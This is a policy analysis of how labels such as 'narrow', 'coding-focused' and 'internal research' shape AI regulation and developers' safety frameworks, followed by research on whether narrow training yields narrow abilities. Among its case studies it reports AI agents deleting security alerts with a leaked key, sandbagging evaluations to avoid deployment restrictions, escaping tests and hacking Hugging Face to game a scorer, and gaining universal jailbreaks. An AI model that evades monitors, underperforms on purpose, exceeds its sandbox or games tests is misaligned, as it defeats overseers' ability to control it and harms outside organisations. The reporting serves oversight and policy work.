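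New York's RAISE Act also sets its line at 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a test based on compute spending and covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have caught some capable models with low compute figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

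President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. The lower threshold made sense because these models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and some are used in one of the domains that matter most for catastrophic risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither state law has a comparable rule.

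South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by decree, currently 10²⁶ operations. The decree adds further conditions, but the Act doesn't require the system to be general-purpose. A very large single-task model could in principle fall under the Korean rule but not the EU's. For now this difference is mostly theoretical, since hardly anyone would use that much compute to train a model for one task.

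### Two products under every test

Suppose one company trains a coding agent on a broad mix of text and code, using 3×10²⁵ operations, and another trains a protein-design model only on protein sequences, using 10²⁴ operations. Both companies earn more than $500 million a year and release their products in the EU and the United States in late 2026.

| Test | Coding agent | Protein-design model |
|---|---|---|
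| EU general-purpose model | Yes | Probably not |
| EU systemic risk | Presumed | No |
| EU high-risk system | Only if sold for a listed use | Only as part of certain regulated products |
| California frontier model | No | No |
| New York frontier model, from 2027 | No, at least on compute | No |
| US reporting under the 2023 order | No | Yes, until January 2025 |
| South Korean safety duties | No | No |

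The coding agent exceeds the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model by a factor of 300, and its code counts as text. The company could still try to show that the model does only a narrow set of tasks competently. That would be very difficult if the training data were broad, and the strong virology score of OpenAI's Codex-Max counts against such an argument. The company would have a better case if it had trained the model only on code. None of the Commission's examples covers that situation, and it's unclear whether writing software is one task or many.

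The coding agent's model is general-purpose and was trained with three times the compute needed for the presumption, so it has to meet the systemic-risk duties from the start. The company's most promising argument would be that other models are now much more capable. The Commission might agree if the company could show this with benchmark results.

In California the same model is 7×10²⁵ operations below the threshold for a frontier model. If the company later used more than 7×10²⁵ further operations to train it with reinforcement learning, it would become a frontier model without a new product launch, under the same name and coding label.

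The protein model is harder to classify in the EU. It was trained with ten times the compute in the Commission's rough criterion, and it produces strings of letters that stand for amino acids. Nobody can use those strings to hold a conversation or explain a plan, so they aren't language in the sense that concerned the Commission. Even if they counted as text, the model would qualify as an exception because it can only design proteins. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk, so it couldn't designate this one. If the company developed the model and put it into service solely for scientific research, the Act wouldn't apply to it.

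The "narrow" label is accurate for the protein model, so the model falls outside every catastrophic-risk duty now in force in these places, although a model that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin. The coding agent is subject to the EU's full set of duties despite its label. Compute and generality are reasonable proxies for the danger of a language model but poor ones for a specialized biological model, where the domain matters more.

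A rule like the one in the 2023 order would cover the protein model, but it would also cover models that design enzymes for laundry detergent. It would therefore work better as a trigger for reporting and a quick screening than for all the frontier duties.

### Staying on the easier side of the line

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies the ways a company might escape the AI Act's burdens without breaking it. The paper uses the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%, which gives companies a motive to avoid it.

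Their taxonomy has three tiers. In the first, a company tries to keep its product out of the Act's scope altogether. For example, it might have a person approve each output and then argue that the system has no real autonomy. This would turn the tool label into a legal argument, but probably a weak one, because the Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and includes recommendations among the outputs. Software that only advises a human therefore seems to fall within it.

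In the second tier, a company accepts that the Act would normally apply but claims an exemption, such as those for research and open-source software. Japan did something similar when it killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules.

In the third tier, a company aims for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler similarly designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Most of the labels in this debate belong here. When a customer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, the customer becomes the provider and takes over the duties. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the purpose narrowly and to be, as Yew and colleagues put it, "unimaginative" about what customers might do.

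The "general-purpose" label can also help a company avoid scrutiny, so a regulator who distrusts only the word "narrow" would miss some cases. Education is a listed use, so a system built for schools may count as high-risk. If a company instead releases a similar product as a general-purpose model and mentions schools as one of many uses, the company may face fewer requirements.

Companies could also stay under the 10²⁵ threshold by building smaller models, distilling large ones, or spreading training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute. Or they could choose benchmarks on which their models do badly. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models so that a password in the prompt controlled their benchmark performance. Volkswagen used a comparable trick to pass emissions tests. Such manipulation is a problem for the Article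 52 procedure, in which a provider submits its own benchmark results to show that its model is weak. The Commission would be wise to run its own tests before accepting those results.

Nearly all of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, and they note that courts may reject some of the tactics. They also concede that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. A developer may train a smaller model just because it is cheaper to run. Their main remedy for gaming the categories is independent third-party risk assessment. This would help whatever the developer's motive, because an outside assessor can measure what a model does without deciding why the company built it that way.

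### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

The exemption for research was first seriously tested in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

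OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

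Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. Several provisions support them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

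Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, combines the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market to conclude that the duties to evaluate a model, report incidents and keep it secure all presuppose that someone has placed the model on the market. OpenAI's case fits this argument because the company's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), attributes the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

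Article 2(8) doesn't protect "testing in real world conditions", but an agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company is a poor fit for that exception. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. Neither company planned to test its agent on other people's servers.

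The Commission has a better argument based on when the duties apply. The Commission considers a model to be the same one from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, and expects the provider to assess systemic risks throughout. If a company later releases a model that escaped during testing, the Commission could argue that the escape exposed a failure in the required risk assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is harder to make about a model that the company never releases.

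Even an unreleased model may count as being on the market if the company uses it in its business. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, says in its FAQ that models count if they are used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A developer that uses an unreleased model every day to write and maintain the software behind its European chatbot, for example, could hardly describe that use as purely research. It could do so more plausibly if staff only ran experiments on the model.

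This distinction matters because internal use can last a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that some internal models may never reach the public. Developers increasingly use such models to help build their successors. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its own use, but the Act covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

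There are good reasons to exempt real testing. A developer has to try out dangerous abilities before it can decide whether to release a model, and heavy duties on every experiment could lead it to run fewer of them. These reasons are much weaker for exempting the security around the tests, because a developer required to keep a test agent away from other people's computers can still learn what the agent can do.

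"Internal research" may therefore be a more powerful label than "narrow" or "tool". If it is legally valid, it removes a model from the Act's duties even when the developer agrees that the model is broad, autonomous and at the frontier. California leaves less room for this label because, as Pistillo points out, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law names development as a trigger for regulation, though the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin when a company deploys a model.

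## How safety frameworks and system cards use the labels

Where the law sets no duty, developers decide which models to test and what to publish about them. California's Senate Bill 53 gives these decisions some legal weight by requiring large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI, which has given its reasons publicly.

### GPT-4.1's missing system card

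OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 nevertheless solved 54.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with about 33% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model.

The label was accurate as a comparison with the leading models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored above 60% on the same test. Two days later, OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, with a system card.

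OpenAI had never promised a system card for every model. In July 2023 it and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on significant new models with the results of safety tests. That commitment covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier.

The commitment covered GPT-4.1 if "current" refers to the frontier as it stood in July 2023, since GPT-4.1 was clearly stronger than GPT-4, but not if the frontier moves as the industry advances. The second reading is more natural, though it lacks the fixed date that METR recommends for such exemptions.

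Critics mostly objected that a model's risk depends on what it can do, regardless of whether other models are more capable. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, though he acknowledged that they are voluntary.

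A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, with test results for several of its models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This is a better argument than the label alone, because OpenAI had tested o3 for dangerous capabilities and rated it below High in every category. A weaker model would probably have rated below High too.

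But the hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. It had no dangerous-capability results for GPT-4.1, so readers still had to infer them from o3's. A short system card in April could have set out the comparison with o3 and supported it with a few small tests.

### Coding models with full system cards

The "coding-focused" label had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI discounted the conversation tests but still ran them and published the scores. The tests covered thirteen categories of harmful or sensitive conversation and concentrated on cases that earlier models had handled badly. Codex-Max did at least as well as the general model, GPT-5.1-thinking, in twelve of the categories. In the thirteenth, mental health, 51.9% of its answers stayed within OpenAI's rules, against 68.4% for the general model.

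That low score does little harm if people use the product only to write code, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for discounting it. The case gets weaker as people use Codex for more than coding. Because OpenAI published the score, outsiders can at least reconsider what it means when the product changes, which they couldn't do if the company had skipped the test.

OpenAI also ran tests because of the label that a chatbot would hardly need. A coding agent can delete files, so the company measured how well Codex-Max avoided destroying a user's changes. The model scored 0.75, up from 0.66 for an earlier coding model. OpenAI also checked whether the agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and whether it would refuse to write malware.

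The label made no difference to the biology rating. On a multiple-choice test of the obscure, practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would probably lack, Codex-Max scored 77%, close to the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI rated both Codex-Max and the later GPT-5.3-Codex High in biology.

Low scores on such tests are weaker evidence than high ones, because a model can underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI partly allows for such problems by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

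### What the cybersecurity tests measured

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI considers that rating only if a model does well on all three tests it uses as warning signs. On two of them, GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched the older model on professional-level hacking puzzles and scored 90%, against 87%, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

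The scores differed most on the third test, the Cyber Range. OpenAI builds simulated computer networks and gives the model a broad objective, such as stealing a particular file. The model has to plan the attack, find weaknesses and combine them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53%). The older Codex-Max had passed 9, so scores haven't risen with every release.

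An 80% pass rate doesn't mean that the model's attacks work 80% of the time. The model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if one succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, then

chance of passing = 1 − (1 − p)^16

If p were only 10%, the model would still pass about 81% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure the threat from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the figure would be too high if a defender reacted to the first failed attempt.

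The range mostly leaves out such defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its scenarios don't represent a hardened target, where monitoring might interrupt an attack, and that they contain less clutter than a real network, which makes the best route easier to find. In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

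One Cyber Range scenario tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could avoid detection. The model set off too many alerts, and the system locked it out. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, used the key to delete the alerts and reached its target. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success, and OpenAI counted the scenario as a failure. The pass rate does not reflect this behavior, which is at least as relevant to safety as the rate itself.

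Because of the High rating, OpenAI added safeguards for public use. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations about hacking, and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. In 1,375 hours of work, testers still found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that consistently get around the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that it would still monitor the accounts of people who used them.

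### The autonomy condition

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a different set of safeguards, those for the model's use inside OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High cybersecurity rating calls for protections against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means the model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

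In a note in the model's system card, OpenAI called the wording of this rule ambiguous and limited the rule to models that also have long-range autonomy. It promised to make this limit explicit in a later version.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a few days after the release that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a company spokesperson was confident OpenAI had complied. The spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that the company's own experts had confirmed this.

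Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that the law requires only that a company follow its plan, which it may choose and change itself, and not lie about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

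OpenAI's rule makes some sense. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its goal after an hour is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage than one that can stay on task for a week. OpenAI also reported some evidence that the model had little tendency toward sabotage.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed, and much of it comes from the same system card. OpenAI described the model as suited to "long-running tasks" and interpreted the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular found that it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it. "Improved" autonomy could also still be below whatever level OpenAI had in mind.

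But OpenAI had not set a level, and it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench because it had no robust test. So nobody outside the company could check whether the model fell short, and it's unclear whether anyone inside could.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about the cybersecurity rating, because it treated the lack of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards off. If it had taken the same precautionary approach to autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the framework.

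Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would probably have had to build better safeguards or limit its own use of the model. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it checked the model's actions only afterwards. The company acknowledged that this could not prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

Apollo Research's results were another reason for caution. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and didn't show whether the model could hide what it was doing, but Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on such limits.

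### The July 2026 breach

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research prototype responsible for most of the activity. No person directed the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were trying to do well on a test, parts of which may have been impossible to solve.

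At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the central week of the incident. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

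Johnston saw this as vindication. "But the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly has long-range autonomy," he told Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asking where the safeguards were now. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the agents had reportedly worked for days without human direction. On OpenAI's own reading of the framework, both conditions for the safeguards seemed to be met.

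The breach doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. OpenAI traced some of the prototype's behavior to training runs in May and June, in which agents learned to exploit their surroundings and communicate without permission. The Midas Project could have been right about the framework's wording and wrong about the model, or the reverse.

The breach does weaken the case for waiting for proof of autonomy. In February, OpenAI described a hypothetical danger in which a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy escapes or sabotages research. Within half a year, some of its models had escaped. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that monitoring had not been running on the prototype because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. If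 a company switches on a safeguard only after it recognizes an ability, the safeguard will come too late whenever the company is slow to recognize that ability.

The incident also raises a problem with how to define autonomy. Agents left notes for one another, shared discoveries and continued each other's work. OpenAI concluded that this amplified their abilities well beyond what one agent might achieve alone. Suppose each agent can work usefully for only six hours. If it leaves good notes for another agent to use, the group can pursue the same aim for days. A test of how long a single agent can work would not detect this, so a developer could truthfully report low autonomy for each agent even if the group was highly autonomous.

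It's less clear that the safeguards the critics wanted would have prevented the breach. Those safeguards were for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have argued that a test isn't deployment. Before July the company was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents and many training runs, but it didn't monitor these tests. A rule based on a model's abilities, regardless of where in the company the model runs, would have covered the tests.

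A test of hacking ability has to run without refusals and similar blocks, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitors knowing what had happened.

More alerts alone wouldn't have been enough either. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity linked to the same kind of test, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop.

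### What OpenAI and California did next

The breach started a second argument about the framework, over its highest rating, Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston thought the models involved appeared to qualify as Critical. Johnston was not certain, because the definition mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this but promised a report.

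In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It paused about two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin, a rough indication of what a company saves when a label keeps a model out of scope. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a different model, Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level.

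The new monitoring rule relies much less on labels. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule applies whether the company calls the model a coding agent or a research prototype, and whether or not it plans to release it. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI no longer seems to wait for proof of long-range autonomy before monitoring a model.

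A capability floor also has a weakness, because someone has to judge whether a new model reaches it. They could wrongly place the model just below the floor, repeating the misjudgment that left the prototype unmonitored. A rule that covers every internal use of tools avoids that judgment but costs more.

California's response has focused on the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

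No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and no regulator appears to have decided the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The lawsuit could still matter for the next dispute of that kind because it also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If a court examines what the company told the public about its safeguards, other developers will have a reason to write clearer conditions.

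In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). One useful change would be to require developers to publish any new interpretation of their frameworks before releasing a model that depends on it. OpenAI published its note about autonomy in the same document that announced the model, so outsiders could object only afterwards.

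### Which models other developers assess

Developers can't run months of tests on every minor update, so each needs a rule for deciding which models get a full assessment. These rules differ mostly in whether a model must pass a quick test before the developer can skip the full assessment.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Covering these updates and distilled models is a useful check on the "not frontier" label, but only if OpenAI tests its lesser models enough to notice an unexpected gain.

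The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025 had a more precise rule. Anthropic gave a model a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic judged the increase in effective compute with automated tests in risky domains, so calling a model a coding assistant would not have affected the result.

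Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one means that small improvements add up. If three successive models each improve on the one before by a factor of 1.6, the third is 1.6³, or about 4.1, times ahead of the assessed model and triggers the full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could have kept making such steps without ever reaching the threshold.

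Google DeepMind used a similar approach in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. The company stated an aim, rather than a commitment, to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month interval matters most for specialized products, because a developer can make a model much better at one job with very little extra compute.

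Microsoft reserves deeper assessments for models that show signs of frontier capability, so its rule gives more weight to a model's position relative to the frontier. The rule is defensible, but without published screening results for MAI-Thinking-1, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft tested if the model was weak enough to skip those assessments or assumed it was.

Anthropic, by contrast, published a system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, although it sold the model as a small, fast and cheap alternative to its larger ones. Another company might have used that description to explain why there was no card. Anthropic tested the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, concluded that it posed only limited risks, and reported the results in the card. It then released Haiku under lighter safeguards than it had used for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

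## Experiments on whether narrow training gives narrow abilities

Before testing a model, its developer has to guess what it might be able to do, and a label like "coding model" suggests that it can do little besides code. Researchers have checked whether this is true by comparing scores across released models, and by training models on one subject and testing them on others. They have also found that narrow training can change how a model behaves on topics that never came up in training. Some biological tools, however, could be dangerous even if they never become good at anything else.

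### How closely abilities go together

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared the rankings of the same models on about fifteen benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics. But the square of 0.68 is about 0.46, so rank on one benchmark typically accounts for less than half of the variation in rank on a benchmark in another category.

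The group also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one sum captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive, so models that score high on it tend to do well at everything from graduate-level science to programming. A second sum captured much less of the variation and was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

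Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger general factor that later weakened. On five benchmarks with complete scores for 19 models, one component explained 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of human intelligence. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by one component peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 64% for models from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the last group contains only four models, so one more could change the figure a lot.

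None of this shows that learning one skill teaches a model another. Suppose a developer has one team improving its model's French and another improving its chess, and the teams share nothing. Every release will be better at both, so the scores will correlate strongly across releases. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single underlying ability drives all the scores. It counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers have to control what a model learns.

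### Training on mathematics or code

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when its final answer was right. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. The scores are percentages:

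| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved the model's science and planning as well as its mathematics. Only reinforcement learning improved programming, while imitation lowered the model's programming score by about a quarter and its score for following instructions by more than a third. The planning gain may be partly misleading, since the untrained model may have had trouble with the answer format. Huan and colleagues also tested more than twenty models that developers had already tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer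 their gains to other fields, and the tuning method predicted which ones did.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Where and What to Reward?* with a smaller model and only 5,000 mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning on these problems, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems included almost no programming. Training on open-ended chat instead raised it to 82.3%. Mathematics training also improved the model's conversation, raising its win rate on a test of open-ended answers from 4.3% to 29.9%, but chat training raised it to 61.2%.

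Some skills improve little when a model is trained on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Its mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 percentage points whichever subject it was trained on. Its score on logic problems rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but was 33% or lower after training on any of the other subjects. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included plenty of mathematics but few problems like the logic ones.

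If they are right, a short course of narrow training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained from broad training. The broad abilities of a coding product built on a general model would then come from that model, and further training in one field could draw out some of them. A model without broad training would have much less to draw out, but these experiments didn't include one.

The evidence on code is more mixed. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on programming examples, or on an equal mix of code and ordinary text, generally gave leading or competitive results on language, mathematics and programming tests. Structure seemed to matter most. Pseudocode could work as well as real code, and code with misleading comments was still useful if it kept its surface patterns.

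Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, got nearly the opposite result when they trained models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. For one model, they removed standalone program code from the training data and replaced it with more of the other data. The model trained with code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the model trained without it. It scored 71.53% lower on one hard test and about the same on simple word problems.

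The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues measured what a model loses in other areas when code takes up part of a fixed training budget, which doesn't show that adding code to a finished model damages its mathematics. They also kept text that mixes code with explanation in both versions, and they think such text accounts for much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code. Training on mathematics does seem to carry over to other tasks more than training on code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that a model trained to pick the best of several mathematical answers also got better at picking programs, while training on picking programs did little for picking mathematical answers.

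### What specialization costs

Specialization can also make a model worse at other things, and large enough losses would support a claim that its abilities are narrow. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared specialized coding and mathematics models from the Qwen family with the general models they came from. It counted the questions a model answered correctly before specialization but incorrectly afterward, and corrected for lucky guesses. The losses were low to moderate. They were greater for the mathematics models than for the coding models, and they shrank as model size increased. Gains outside the specialty were also small.

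Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was probably still in the model. When asked who had been president of the United States, a coding model might add a block of code to its reply, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the right format reduced the problem. A developer who relied on the lower score could mistake badly formatted answers for missing knowledge.

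Studies of medical models give a rough idea of how much general ability is lost. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medicine lowered a model's average score on general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3. A gentler method kept the average at 84.5 and did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the medical questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that its medical version of Google's Gemma-3-27B lost 6.5 points on general tests, while MedGemma, Google's own medical version, lost 1.9.

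In other projects, models lost almost no general ability. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes two models whose general scores held steady or rose slightly after fine-tuning on German law. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes models that were trained on clinical text and then each merged with its original version. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or beat the original's average on general tests. Harmon and colleagues found that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, so the result may depend on the method.

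Even after one of the larger losses, a drop from 86 to 81 on general benchmarks, a medical assistant is still a broad model. These benchmarks also don't test for help with weapons. OpenAI's Codex models kept a High rating in biology despite their coding focus.

### A narrow lesson that changed behavior

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses its abilities as well as how strong they are. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that a model trained to write insecure code gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. A fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

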